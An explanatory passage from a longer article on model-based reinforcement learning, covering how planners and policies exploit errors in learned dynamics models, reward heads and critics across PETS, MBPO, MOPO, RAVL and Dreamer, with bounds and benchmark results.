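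The same work includes an example with a safety limit. In a simulated chemical reactor, the planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour by adjusting three valves, using a model trained on about 500,000 steps of ordinary operation. It optimized a single 30-hour plan with 10,000 iterations of Adam, and the plan then ran without replanning. Without the autoencoder, the valve settings jumped abruptly and the plant departed from its predicted course. The pressure exceeded the shutdown limit of 3,000 kilopascals, even though the plan's objective included a target pressure of 2,850. The search had led to plans where the model was wrong, despite plentiful data and only three controls. With the autoencoder, the planner reached the production target in about ten hours, much faster than the engineers' original controller.

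The penalty also discourages exploration. Agents trained with it learned to run within a couple of episodes, but stopped improving after about ten and fell short of PETS's final performance. Adding random noise to their actions helped, which suggests a lack of new experience was at least part of the problem.

A planner might also exploit the autoencoder. Boney and colleagues raise this objection, but argue that the autoencoder is safe because it models the direction towards familiar data instead of estimating how probable the data are. Their argument applies better to gradient-based search than to the cross-entropy method, which uses only the size of the penalty and not that direction.

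### Objective mismatch

Researchers usually evaluate a dynamics model by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to real transitions that it did not train on. Lambert and colleagues tested whether likelihood predicts how well a planner performs with the model. They call the conflict between training for prediction and planning for reward "objective mismatch". They trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of Half Cheetah, then correlated the models' log-likelihoods with the rewards earned by planning with them. A correlation of 1 would mean that likelihood predicts reward perfectly.

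| Data used to measure likelihood | Cart and pole | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Data collected by PETS | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Model accuracy across the whole range of states had almost no value for predicting control performance on the cart and pole, where most states never matter for the task. In a further comparison on Half Cheetah, measuring likelihood on unbroken stretches of a trajectory instead of shuffled single steps raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.63. Some of that gain came from larger batches, which alone gave 0.54.

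Lambert and colleagues then constructed an extreme case. They took a cart-and-pole model from the end of a PETS run, with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and used an evolutionary search to adjust its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search objective was to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. The planned actions looked mostly the same as before, except around one moment early in the episode.

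In this experiment the search changed the model to mislead the planner, whereas in model exploitation the search changes the plan. The result shows that a model with a good likelihood can still have errors that ruin control, but not that ordinary training often produces such errors. It also explains why held-out prediction error is a poor safeguard against exploitation. That error is an average over recorded transitions, and a single badly predicted transition may be enough to make a planner choose the wrong plan.

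A partial remedy was to give transitions near the best trajectory more weight in training. This improved performance with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Data too close to that trajectory made the planner worse, because small deviations took it into states the model had not learned. A model used for planning therefore also has to be accurate in the states around a good trajectory.

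### Later planners

Researchers still use PETS as a test bed. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) keeps its short planning horizon and five-member ensemble, and compares ways of training the members. *Dream-MPC* also keeps the short horizon and constant replanning, but it uses gradient steps, a kind of search that failed on Half Cheetah without the autoencoder. Dream-MPC's small return gap on the pendulum is only mildly reassuring, because Boney and colleagues also found no exploitation on their simplest task.

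## MBPO (2019) and MOPO (2020): short simulated rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

PETS limits the build-up of prediction errors by replanning from a measured state before every action. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits it in a similar way during policy training. Each simulated rollout starts from a state the agent actually visited and stops after a few steps, sometimes after only one.

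### How MBPO trains a policy

MBPO passes its imagined experience to Soft Actor-Critic, one of the model-free methods that PETS matched on Half Cheetah. Soft Actor-Critic trains a policy together with a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each transition from s to s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

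The critic's estimate at s′ replaces all the rewards after the first. This is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn about distant rewards from single-step rollouts.

MBPO's world model is an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks much like those in PETS, except that they also predict the reward. For each step in the real environment, MBPO picks 400 stored states at random, runs the current policy from each for k imagined steps, and saves the results. Each imagined step is predicted by a randomly chosen network. MBPO then makes 20 to 40 updates, more than a model-free method can usually make per real step without becoming unstable.

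On Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that Soft Actor-Critic reached after 3 million. On Hopper, lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, but using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, even though Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough for that length. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

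### Model error, policy shift and the horizon

Janner and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the real return of a policy trained in a model. It depends on two error terms, both expressed as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The model error, ε_m, is the average distance between the predicted and real next steps on states that the old, data-collecting policy visits, taken at the worst time step. The policy shift, ε_π, is the largest distance in any state between the action choices of the new policy and those of the old one. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, then

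J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ) ].

The bracketed term is a penalty on the predicted return. If training raises the predicted return by more than this penalty, the real return must also improve.

The horizon 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the first term because the predicted and real distributions over states can differ by t times the one-step error after t steps, and the return sums these differences over all the steps. The policy shift counts twice in this term because the proof compares the new policy with the old one in the real environment, then the old policy in the real environment with the new one in the model. The last term accounts for the different rewards that the two policies can earn in the same state.

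Starting from real states changes the calculation. Let J_branch be the return of a hybrid trajectory in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to a branching point and the new policy then acts in the model for k steps. After collecting terms, the bound becomes

J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2 r_max [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + 2ε_π / (1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ].

Model error now accumulates over only k steps, so the part of the penalty due to model error grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. The table shows only that part, for a model error of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1.

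| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Model-error penalty, full rollouts | Model-error penalty, five-step branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 100 |

With full rollouts and γ = 0.99, a model that is off by 1% per step could be wrong about the entire return. Five-step branches limit the error from the same model to a tenth of the highest possible return at any horizon.

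The policy shift's contribution to the penalty does not shrink in the same way, because the branches start from states that the old policy chose. If ε_π is also 0.01, the total penalty at γ = 0.99 is 598 for full rollouts and 224 for five-step branches. Both exceed the highest possible return, so neither bound guarantees anything. The penalty is lowest, at 204, when k = 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to the pessimistic assumption that every shift in the policy makes the model correspondingly worse.

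They tested that assumption by training a model on one policy's data, continuing to optimise the policy, and measuring the model's error on each new version. The error rose as the policy moved away, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the error on states that the new policy visits, the penalty simplifies to

2 r_max [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ) ].

Adding one step to a k-step rollout lowers this penalty if ε_m′ is smaller than γᵏ ε_π. The model is therefore worth using when its error is smaller than the policy shift. For ε_π = 0.02, ε_m′ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the best length would be 69 steps, well above the lengths that worked best on Hopper. The bound gives a reason to use a model for a limited number of steps, but Janner and colleagues still had to find that number by experiment.

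### Janner and colleagues' check for exploitation

Short branches also give a policy less opportunity to exploit the model. The Doom controller could steer the simulator's memory further from anything in the real game, whereas an MBPO rollout soon ends and the next one starts from a real state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, a 2024 follow-up to MBPO, points out that these stored states are also the model's training data, so rollouts begin where the model tends to be accurate. Its method adapts the rollouts to the model's uncertainty.

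Janner and colleagues looked for exploitation directly by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment and plotting its accumulated reward in each. The two returns were highly correlated. On the other tasks, where the models were not always as accurate, the model tended to underestimate the real return, so the return gap was usually negative, the opposite of what exploitation would produce.

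This is good evidence that the world model did not greatly overestimate the final policies' returns, although the detailed comparison covers only one task and the paper does not give the size of the gap. The comparison does not test the critic, whose estimate the policy maximises in MBPO. With one-step rollouts, the model supplies only the first reward and the next state. The model could predict a policy's return accurately over a long rollout even if the critic badly overestimated that policy's value.

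### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset, perhaps collected from human drivers or an older controller, so it cannot use new experience to correct its mistakes before deployment.

The simplest precaution is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but this also rules out improvements that the data do not contain. *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization; Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the policy depart from that behaviour and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the imagined reward.

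### Deriving the penalised reward

The derivation starts from an exact formula for the return gap, a form of the simulation lemma. Suppose the model has the correct reward function but the wrong dynamics. Consider hybrid trajectories under a fixed policy π, in which the model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates the rest. Their return equals the real return J(π) when j = 0 and approaches the predicted return Ĵ(π) as j grows.

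Two neighbouring trajectories in this series differ in a single transition. Let V(s) be the real expected return of the policy from state s. Replacing one real transition with a predicted one changes the value of the next state by

G(s, a) = (average V(s′) under the model) − (average V(s′) in the real environment).

Adding up all the replacements, each discounted according to when it occurs, gives

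Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[ G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the average is over imagined rollouts. Suppose the robot's plan crosses the oil after ten imagined steps. The model places the robot safely on the far side, where the real value would be 50, but the robot really ends up against a shelf, where the value is 10. With γ = 0.99, this one transition adds 0.99¹¹ × 40, or about 36, to the return gap.

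A model error contributes to the gap only if the policy reaches it in simulated rollouts, and optimisation favours policies that reach errors with a positive G. A large error in the predicted state is harmless if the predicted and true states have the same value.

The agent can't compute G, because it knows neither the real dynamics nor V. But if rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so the size of G can't exceed that range multiplied by the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. Suppose u(s, a) is an uncertainty estimate that is never smaller than this distance. Setting λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) gives

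J(π) ≥ the imagined return of π with reward r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

A policy that does well under the penalised reward must therefore do at least as well in reality. If u is a constant ε, the penalties add up to γr_max ε/(1 − γ)², which grows with the square of the horizon, as in the MBPO bound. The advantage of MOPO's form is that u can vary, so a policy is penalised only for uncertainty in the situations it enters, whereas the MBPO bound applies one figure for model error to the whole policy. A later method, CAP, similarly raises the predicted safety cost where the model is uncertain.

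Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the penalised reward has a real return of at least

J(π) − 2λ × (the total discounted u along π's imagined rollouts)

for every other policy π. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underrate π by up to λ times its total uncertainty, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The policy that collected the data should have low uncertainty, so MOPO should never do much worse than it.

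### From the theorem to a working method

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the theoretical λ is 99, so a model error of 1% would nearly cancel the highest possible reward for that step. Yu and colleagues instead treat λ as a setting to tune.

They also had to replace u, because nobody can measure the model's distance from the real environment where there are no data. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance, and MOPO uses the largest predicted standard deviation among the networks. Yu and colleagues state that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also ignores disagreement among the networks' mean predictions. If every network predicted a small spread on the oil but placed the robot in a different spot, the estimate would stay small. Chua and colleagues had already found that predicted variances can collapse to zero away from the data. Taking the largest value makes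 this less likely to matter, since one network with a high variance is enough to raise the penalty.

The rest of MOPO closely follows MBPO. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO on a fixed dataset.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots. They used three robots (Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2D) and four kinds of data: data from a random policy, from a partly trained policy ("medium"), from the whole training history of a policy ("mixed"), and from a medium policy and an expert, combined. The table averages their published scores over the three robots, with 0 corresponding to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Imitation copies the recorded actions, and BRAC-v is a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded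 behaviour.

| Data | MBPO | MOPO | Imitation | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 20.2 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Medium | 15.3 | 29.4 | 23.9 | 53.0 |
| Mixed | 39.8 | 53.2 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Medium-expert | 24.4 | 43.9 | 51.4 | 37.6 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was the medium-expert data for Hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. MOPO did best on the mixed data, which contain a wide range of behaviour, and fell well behind BRAC-v on the medium data. Yu and colleagues suggest that the actions in the medium data vary too little for a model to generalise well.

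Two other tasks required the agent to behave differently from the recorded data. One used recordings of Half Cheetah running but rewarded it for jumping as well. MOPO earned 4,017 on this task, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. In the other, Ant had learned to run straight ahead but now had to run at a 30-degree angle. MOPO earned 2,531, slightly more than the best recorded episode, while MBPO earned only 14.

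The Ant result fits the exploitation account, since the penalty was the main difference between the two methods. The scores show that the penalty helped, but they are all real returns, and without the matching predicted returns it is unclear which error the penalty prevented.

### MOReL and COMBO

*MOReL* (2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a strict boundary. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, according to an estimate of the model's accuracy. A simulated rollout that reaches an unknown pair receives a large negative reward and moves to an absorbing state called HALT. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps on the way back to familiar states.

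Both methods depend on recognising where the model is unreliable. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) object that uncertainty estimates for deep networks can be "difficult and unreliable", and report cases where inaccurate estimates led to poor performance. COMBO trains the critic on both real and simulated data without estimating uncertainty, and adds a term that lowers the critic's values for simulated states and actions outside the dataset.

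An inaccurate uncertainty estimate can still be useful. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports higher scores for MOPO than for COMBO on nine of twelve D4RL datasets. Researchers also still use MOPO's penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with PPO to train policies for real robots.

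### Failure with a perfect model

If offline methods fail because policies exploit errors in the dynamics model, a perfect model should solve the problem. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and reward, leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. All the uncertainty penalties then drop to zero, so MOPO and similar methods become the same algorithm. The table averages results over three datasets per robot, with six training runs per dataset. MOBILE is a recent method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own method.

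| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2D | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. Some states, which they call edge-of-reach states, are so far from the dataset that an imagined rollout can reach them only on its last step. Such a state appears in the training data as the s′ of a final transition, but never as an s from which the agent takes an action. The target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) therefore includes the critic's estimate at that state, but no training update corrects the estimate.

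Suppose an edge-of-reach state is worth 20 but the critic values it at 500. With γ = 0.99, the value of the state before it rises to about 495, the one before that to about 490, and the policy learns to head for the overrated state. Because one network represents all these values, raising them can also raise the estimate at the edge, which then raises the others again. In MBPO's original online setting, the agent would visit the overrated state and collect data there, and later rollouts could start from it, but an offline agent can't collect new data.

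Two further results support this explanation. On Walker2D with a learned model, the critic's values exploded, yet the imagined rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones. With γ = 0.99, rewards of 10 at every step add up to only 1,000. Sims and colleagues estimate that the critic's values would have required rewards of around 100 million.

They also built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane. Rollouts used the true dynamics but lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then began to aim for unvisited places, and finally ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

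RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The critics disagree most where none of them has received corrections, so using the lowest estimate reduces the values at the edge. RAVL has no penalty for uncertain dynamics, yet it nearly matches MOBILE with a learned model and still works with the true dynamics.

Given these results, MOPO's penalties may have worked largely by keeping policies away from states with untrained values. Uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be highest far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie, and Sims and colleagues found that the dynamics penalties correlate with disagreement among the critics. Optimisation still settled on overrated behaviour, but the error was in the critic, not the world model. A full simulated rollout with the true dynamics would have predicted the real return correctly and exposed the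 error.

Sims and colleagues note that models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so the critic's errors dominate. The experiment therefore does not show that errors in the dynamics are harmless. The researchers expect both problems to occur together elsewhere and suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty.

### Longer rollouts as a remedy

If the problem comes from bootstrapping at the end of a short rollout, longer rollouts should reduce it. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train with no uncertainty penalty and rollouts that often last 64 to 512 steps. The critic's estimate at the end of an H-step rollout has weight γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.99 after one step, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

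Their method, NEUBAY, ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. Versions with short rollouts failed because the critic severely overestimated values. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new best results on seven. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same trade-off between bootstrapping bias, which accumulates with short rollouts, and model error, which accumulates with long ones. MBPO's preference for short rollouts thus depends on having new real data to keep the critic accurate.

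Ni and colleagues also illustrate how an uncertainty penalty can reduce an agent's reward. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, but its dataset covers only one, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty about the other machine is about ten times as large, so an agent with a strong penalty never tries it, however well it pays. An agent trained without the penalty, on a range of possible payouts, tries the unknown machine briefly and then keeps to the better one, so it loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. The comparison assumes that a bad trial loses only a few payouts, which would not be true for a robot driving over oil for the first time.

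### From OpenAI Gym to the DeepMind Control Suite

MBPO is one of the Dyna-style methods, which train a policy on a mix of real and model-generated transitions and are named after Sutton's Dyna architecture from around 1990. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested whether the advantage of Dyna-style methods extends beyond the benchmarks they were developed on. They compared MBPO with its base method, Soft Actor-Critic, on six tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, with six runs per task. The two collections use the same physics engine and contain similar robots. Their version of MBPO used one-step rollouts and matched the original's results on Gym.

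MBPO consistently beat Soft Actor-Critic on Gym. But on six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while Soft Actor-Critic learned all six with the same settings. A second Dyna-style method, ALM, showed the same pattern.

The learned models were worse on the failed tasks. Prediction error, as a percentage of the true value's size, settled well below 25% on Gym, above 25% on most of the failed tasks and above 100% on the hopping ones. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share of model-generated data severely reduced the return. But when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave MBPO a perfect one-step model on six Control Suite tasks, it still did not consistently beat Soft Actor-Critic on four of them. Periodically resetting the policy and critic networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but on most tasks it helped Soft Actor-Critic more.

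Model exploitation can't explain most of these failures, because a policy that exploited the model would have high predicted returns. On most of the failed tasks, the critic hugely underestimated returns or predicted almost none. Imagined data worsened overestimation only on the tasks with a four-legged robot.

A follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), identifies a more ordinary cause. MBPO's networks learn to predict the next state and the reward together. On the humanoid task the two had very different scales, so training neglected the reward, and the networks predicted rewards near zero even for states with clearly positive ones. Most of the critic's training data therefore falsely showed the agent earning almost no reward, whatever it did. The networks also predicted the change in the state instead of the new state itself, which made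 their predictions on this task much more uncertain.

Rescaling each output separately and predicting the next state directly fixed both faults. On the humanoid task, performance improved consistently only when both changes were made. With these fixes, MBPO beat Soft Actor-Critic on five of seven tasks where the original had failed, and kept its strong results on Gym. These results largely overturn the first paper's conclusion that the gap was fundamental, although some of the diagnostic measurements come from a single training run.

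Two related algorithms that filter, penalise or reject imagined data based on the model's uncertainty failed in the same way until they were given the same fix. An uncertainty penalty can only lower an imagined reward, so it doesn't help when the reward head already predicts rewards that are too low.

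## Dreamer: policies trained on imagined rewards

MBPO failed on the humanoid task because its learned rewards were far too low. Rewards that are too high are harder to notice because training then appears to go well. Dreamer, a family of agents that began with *Dream to Control* (2019), is especially exposed to such errors because its policy trains entirely in imagined rollouts, where a learned reward head supplies every reward.

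### The world model and the training loop

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state combines a memory, which the network updates at every step, with randomly drawn numbers that represent what the agent can't predict with certainty. In the implementation *Dream-MPC* used for its Dreamer experiments, the memory has 200 numbers and the random part has 30.

While the agent acts, it receives a camera image at every step. A network called the representation model computes the new latent state from the previous one, the action and the image. Another network, the transition model, predicts the new latent state without the image. Training on recorded sequences makes the latent state hold enough information to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. Training also penalises the difference between the two networks' probability distributions, so the transition model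 learns to anticipate what the image will show.

The agent begins with a few episodes of random actions. It then alternates between a block of training updates (100 in *Dream-MPC*'s settings) and one new episode in the real environment. In each update, it samples recorded sequences, trains the world model on them, and imagines 15 steps ahead from every state in those sequences. As in MBPO, the rollouts begin in situations the agent actually encountered.

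A critic, v(s), estimates the return beyond the last imagined step. For each imagined state, the agent computes a target

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁],

working backwards from the end of the rollout, where the target is simply the critic's estimate. The reward head supplies rₜ. At λ = 0 the target uses one predicted reward and leaves the rest to the critic, and at λ = 1 it uses all the predicted rewards in the rollout first. Training moves the critic towards these targets and changes the policy to raise them.

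With the usual values, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, most of the target comes from the critic. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the true value of its state is 100. In a 15-step rollout, the reward head contributes 10.1 to the target and the critic contributes 89.9.

### Policy updates with and without gradients through the model

In *Dream to Control*, the policy learns from gradients that pass through the world model. Every part of the rollout is a neural network, so the program can calculate how a slight change in one action would alter the later latent states, their predicted rewards and the critic's estimates. It then adjusts the policy to raise the total. The gradient can lead towards an error in the reward head as easily as towards a real improvement. Boney and colleagues' Adam planner improved its plans in the same way, and it failed on Half Cheetah until they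 penalised unfamiliar plans.

Other versions use the model only to generate and score rollouts. The 2025 *Nature* version of DreamerV3 uses REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely if the return that followed was above the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was below. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which uses a related rule called PMPO. PMPO uses only whether the return was above or below the estimate, so a rollout that exceeds the estimate by 500 counts no more than one that exceeds it by 0.5.

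PMPO should therefore limit the influence of a few wildly overrated rollouts. But the model still produces the scores, so under any of these rules the policy can learn to repeat behaviour that the model consistently overrates.

Gradients through a model also become less reliable over longer rollouts. On a simple pendulum, *Dream-MPC* found that the gradients' variance grew much more with the planning horizon in a learned model than in the true simulator. This problem differs from exploitation because noisy gradients do not necessarily favour behaviour the model overrates.

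### How the dynamics, reward head and critic can each be too optimistic

The transition model can predict a better latent state than the agent would really reach, such as one in which a robot is safely past an oil patch. The policy also takes as input the same latent state that the model uses to make its next prediction. That kind of access helped the Doom controller extinguish fireballs.

Even if the transition model is right, the reward head can overestimate the reward for a predicted state, and the critic can overestimate the return that follows. Errors in the reward head also spread to the critic. If the head's estimate is 0.1 too high at every imagined step, the critic's target for the first state is initially 1.0 too high. The critic learns this inflated target, and later targets use the critic's estimates, so the error grows until those estimates are 10 too high. In the original Dreamer,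 the critic trains only on imagined rollouts, so no real reward corrects it directly.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the contributions of the reward head and the dynamics. Let ε_rew and ε_dyn be the largest errors that the learned reward and dynamics make in any situation. Let L_r, L_f and L_π be limits on how strongly the reward, the dynamics and the policy respond to a change in their inputs. For deterministic dynamics, the size of the return gap is at most

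ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))],

provided that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_f = L_π = 0.5, the reward error is multiplied by 10 and the dynamics error by about 42. A dynamics error counts for more in this example because it also shifts the states that follow. The bound held in all 525 synthetic test cases, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap, so it says little about how large a gap to expect.

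The analysis of REINFORCE is more informative about exploitation. Averaging over many rollouts removes random errors in the rewards but not systematic ones. If B(π) is the average amount by which reward errors inflate the return of policy π, the expected gradient is the true gradient plus the gradient of B. An error that adds the same amount to every policy's return therefore has no effect on training, but one that favours some behaviour pushes the policy towards it. This result assumes that the trajectories follow the true dynamics, so it isolates the effect of a faulty reward function.

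Scores can also be inflated when imagined rollouts continue past the end of an episode. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes an agent that imagines trajectories and trains its policy to imitate the best-scoring ones. Its episodes lasted about 10 steps and its imagined rollouts 15, so 99.7% of the rollouts reached an ending before their last step. A simple scoring rule still added the predicted rewards and the critic's final estimate after that point, although these came from latent states on which the model had never trained. The world model detected endings well, so the fault was in the scoring.

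The remedy uses cₖ, the predicted probability that the episode continues after step k. Multiplying these probabilities up to step t gives the chance that the imagined episode gets that far, and the new score weights later rewards and values by this chance. If the model predicts a 2% chance that an episode continues past step 10, a critic's estimate of 50 from beyond that point adds only 1 to the score before discounting. Dreamer 4 includes a similar continuation factor in its targets.

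### Rewards for states that cannot occur

Timor and colleagues also measured how quickly the errors of the reward and dynamics models shrink with more data. In a synthetic environment, ten times as much data reduced the reward model's squared error by a factor of about 9, but the dynamics model's by a factor of only 1.3. This suggests that the reward is easier to learn than the dynamics, at least on real transitions, the only kind tested.

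Dreamer's reward head learns to predict the environment's true reward from latent states, as *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. During training, those states come from recorded experience, including the camera images. In an imagined rollout, they come from the transition model instead. Training brings the two kinds of state closer together for recorded actions, but a new policy may take actions that lead to latent states no real image would produce, and the head still predicts a reward for them. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer later added a cost head to this architecture.

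*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied this problem in a small video game. The agent controls a spaceship and loses 1 point for each bullet it fires at three targets. A hit in the middle of a target earns 20 points, and any other hit earns 10. The screen then shows an explosion whose shape depends on how many points the hit earned.

The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small area of the previous screen. For some of the target's pixels, this area is too small to include the bullet below the target, so the model draws a malformed explosion. Data from the real game can't show what reward this screen should have, because the screen never appears there. A hand-written reward function that recognises every real explosion might give it 0, even though 20 would be more useful for planning.

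Talvitie's answer is to run the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. Suppose that after t steps the game is in state sₜ and the model in state zₜ. The "hallucinated reward error" is

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|,

where R is the real reward and R̂ the learned one. The value that the model assigns to the rollout policy can't be wrong by more than this sum on average. Earlier bounds in effect charged the largest possible reward error whenever the model predicted a wrong state. Under Talvitie's bound, a wrong state does no harm if it receives the right reward. The training method follows directly: pair each state that the model generates with the real reward from the same step.

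In the experiments, a planner evaluated each action using 50 random rollouts of 20 steps. The dynamics model had already trained on its own generated screens, which kept its rollouts stable, but it still couldn't draw explosions correctly. Planning failed with the hand-written reward function and did poorly with a reward model trained on real screens. A reward model trained on generated screens brought performance close to that of planning with a perfect model.

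These results show that a reward function can be perfect on real states and useless inside a learned model. They do not demonstrate exploitation, because the typical error in this game was a missing reward, which discourages a planner from shooting. The same lack of data could also lead a reward head to give 20 points to a meaningless smudge, and a policy trained on those rewards would learn to produce smudges.

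Talvitie's guarantee requires a deterministic environment and a rollout policy that ignores the current state, so it does not cover a Dreamer policy, which reacts to the latent state. Once the model and the environment diverge, the policy takes different actions in each, and the real reward at step t may belong to an entirely different situation from the one in the model. Replaying recorded actions in the model would match the real rewards to the model's states again, but only for behaviour already in the data.

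### Predicted and real returns

*Dream-MPC* found the small return gap on Acrobot Swingup, a two-link pendulum task, using a Dreamer agent with an added planner. The planner imagines a 15-step rollout of Dreamer's policy, creates five slightly different versions of the action sequence, improves each with one gradient step, and executes the first action of the best one. *Dream-MPC* concludes from the small gap that the policy may not be exploiting the model.

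However, the agent performed poorly on this task, averaging 147 ± 101 out of 1,000, only slightly better than an ordinary Dreamer agent's 134. Predicting low reward for an agent that earns little is a fairly easy test for a reward head. Dream-MPC scored 836 on Cheetah Run, but the paper does not plot predicted returns for that task. It states that the learned model generally tends to estimate rewards accurately, without giving figures for the other tasks. The agent also replanned at every step, so the small gap may not carry over to a Dreamer policy that acts without a planner.

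*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation in terms of how the model ranks policies, so a small gap between predicted and real returns doesn't rule it out. Suppose the model predicts returns of 150 for policy A and 145 for policy B, while the real returns are 140 and 148. Neither prediction is off by more than 10, but the model ranks the worse policy higher. Conversely, a model that overestimates every policy's return by 50 still ranks them correctly. Testing for such reversals would require running several policies in both the model and the environment.

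*Dream-MPC* also measured the critic's errors in TD-MPC2, another agent with a latent world model. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead. On a task where a simulated dog has to run, its critic overestimated the real returns early in training but underestimated them by the end. Earlier work attributed TD-MPC2's overestimation to a mismatch between the learned policy's actions and the planner's actions, which produce the training data. The switch to underestimation suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

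On the same task, the researchers trained a related agent, BMPC, with five critics and found that disagreement among the critics was a strong sign of poor performance. When the policy acted alone, the rank correlation between disagreement and an episode's real return was −0.93. But a measure that identifies bad episodes can still be a poor guide for choosing actions. Using disagreement as a penalty during planning lowered TD-MPC2's average score on all three benchmark collections, and in one humanoid reaching task the score fell from 5,037 to 399.

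### Dreamer 4: training from recorded play

Getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft requires gathering materials and crafting a series of tools, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond during training. After 100 million steps, the agents obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes. They kept playing the real game as they learned, so new experience could correct any behaviour whose reward the model had overestimated.

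Dreamer 4 has no such correction. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never interacts with the game during training. Its world model is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, and has 2 billion parameters, including those of the image compressor. The world model first learns to predict the recorded video. The agent then learns to imitate human actions and to predict the reward for 20 tasks. Finally, reinforcement learning improves the policy in imagined rollouts, while the world model and reward head stay fixed.

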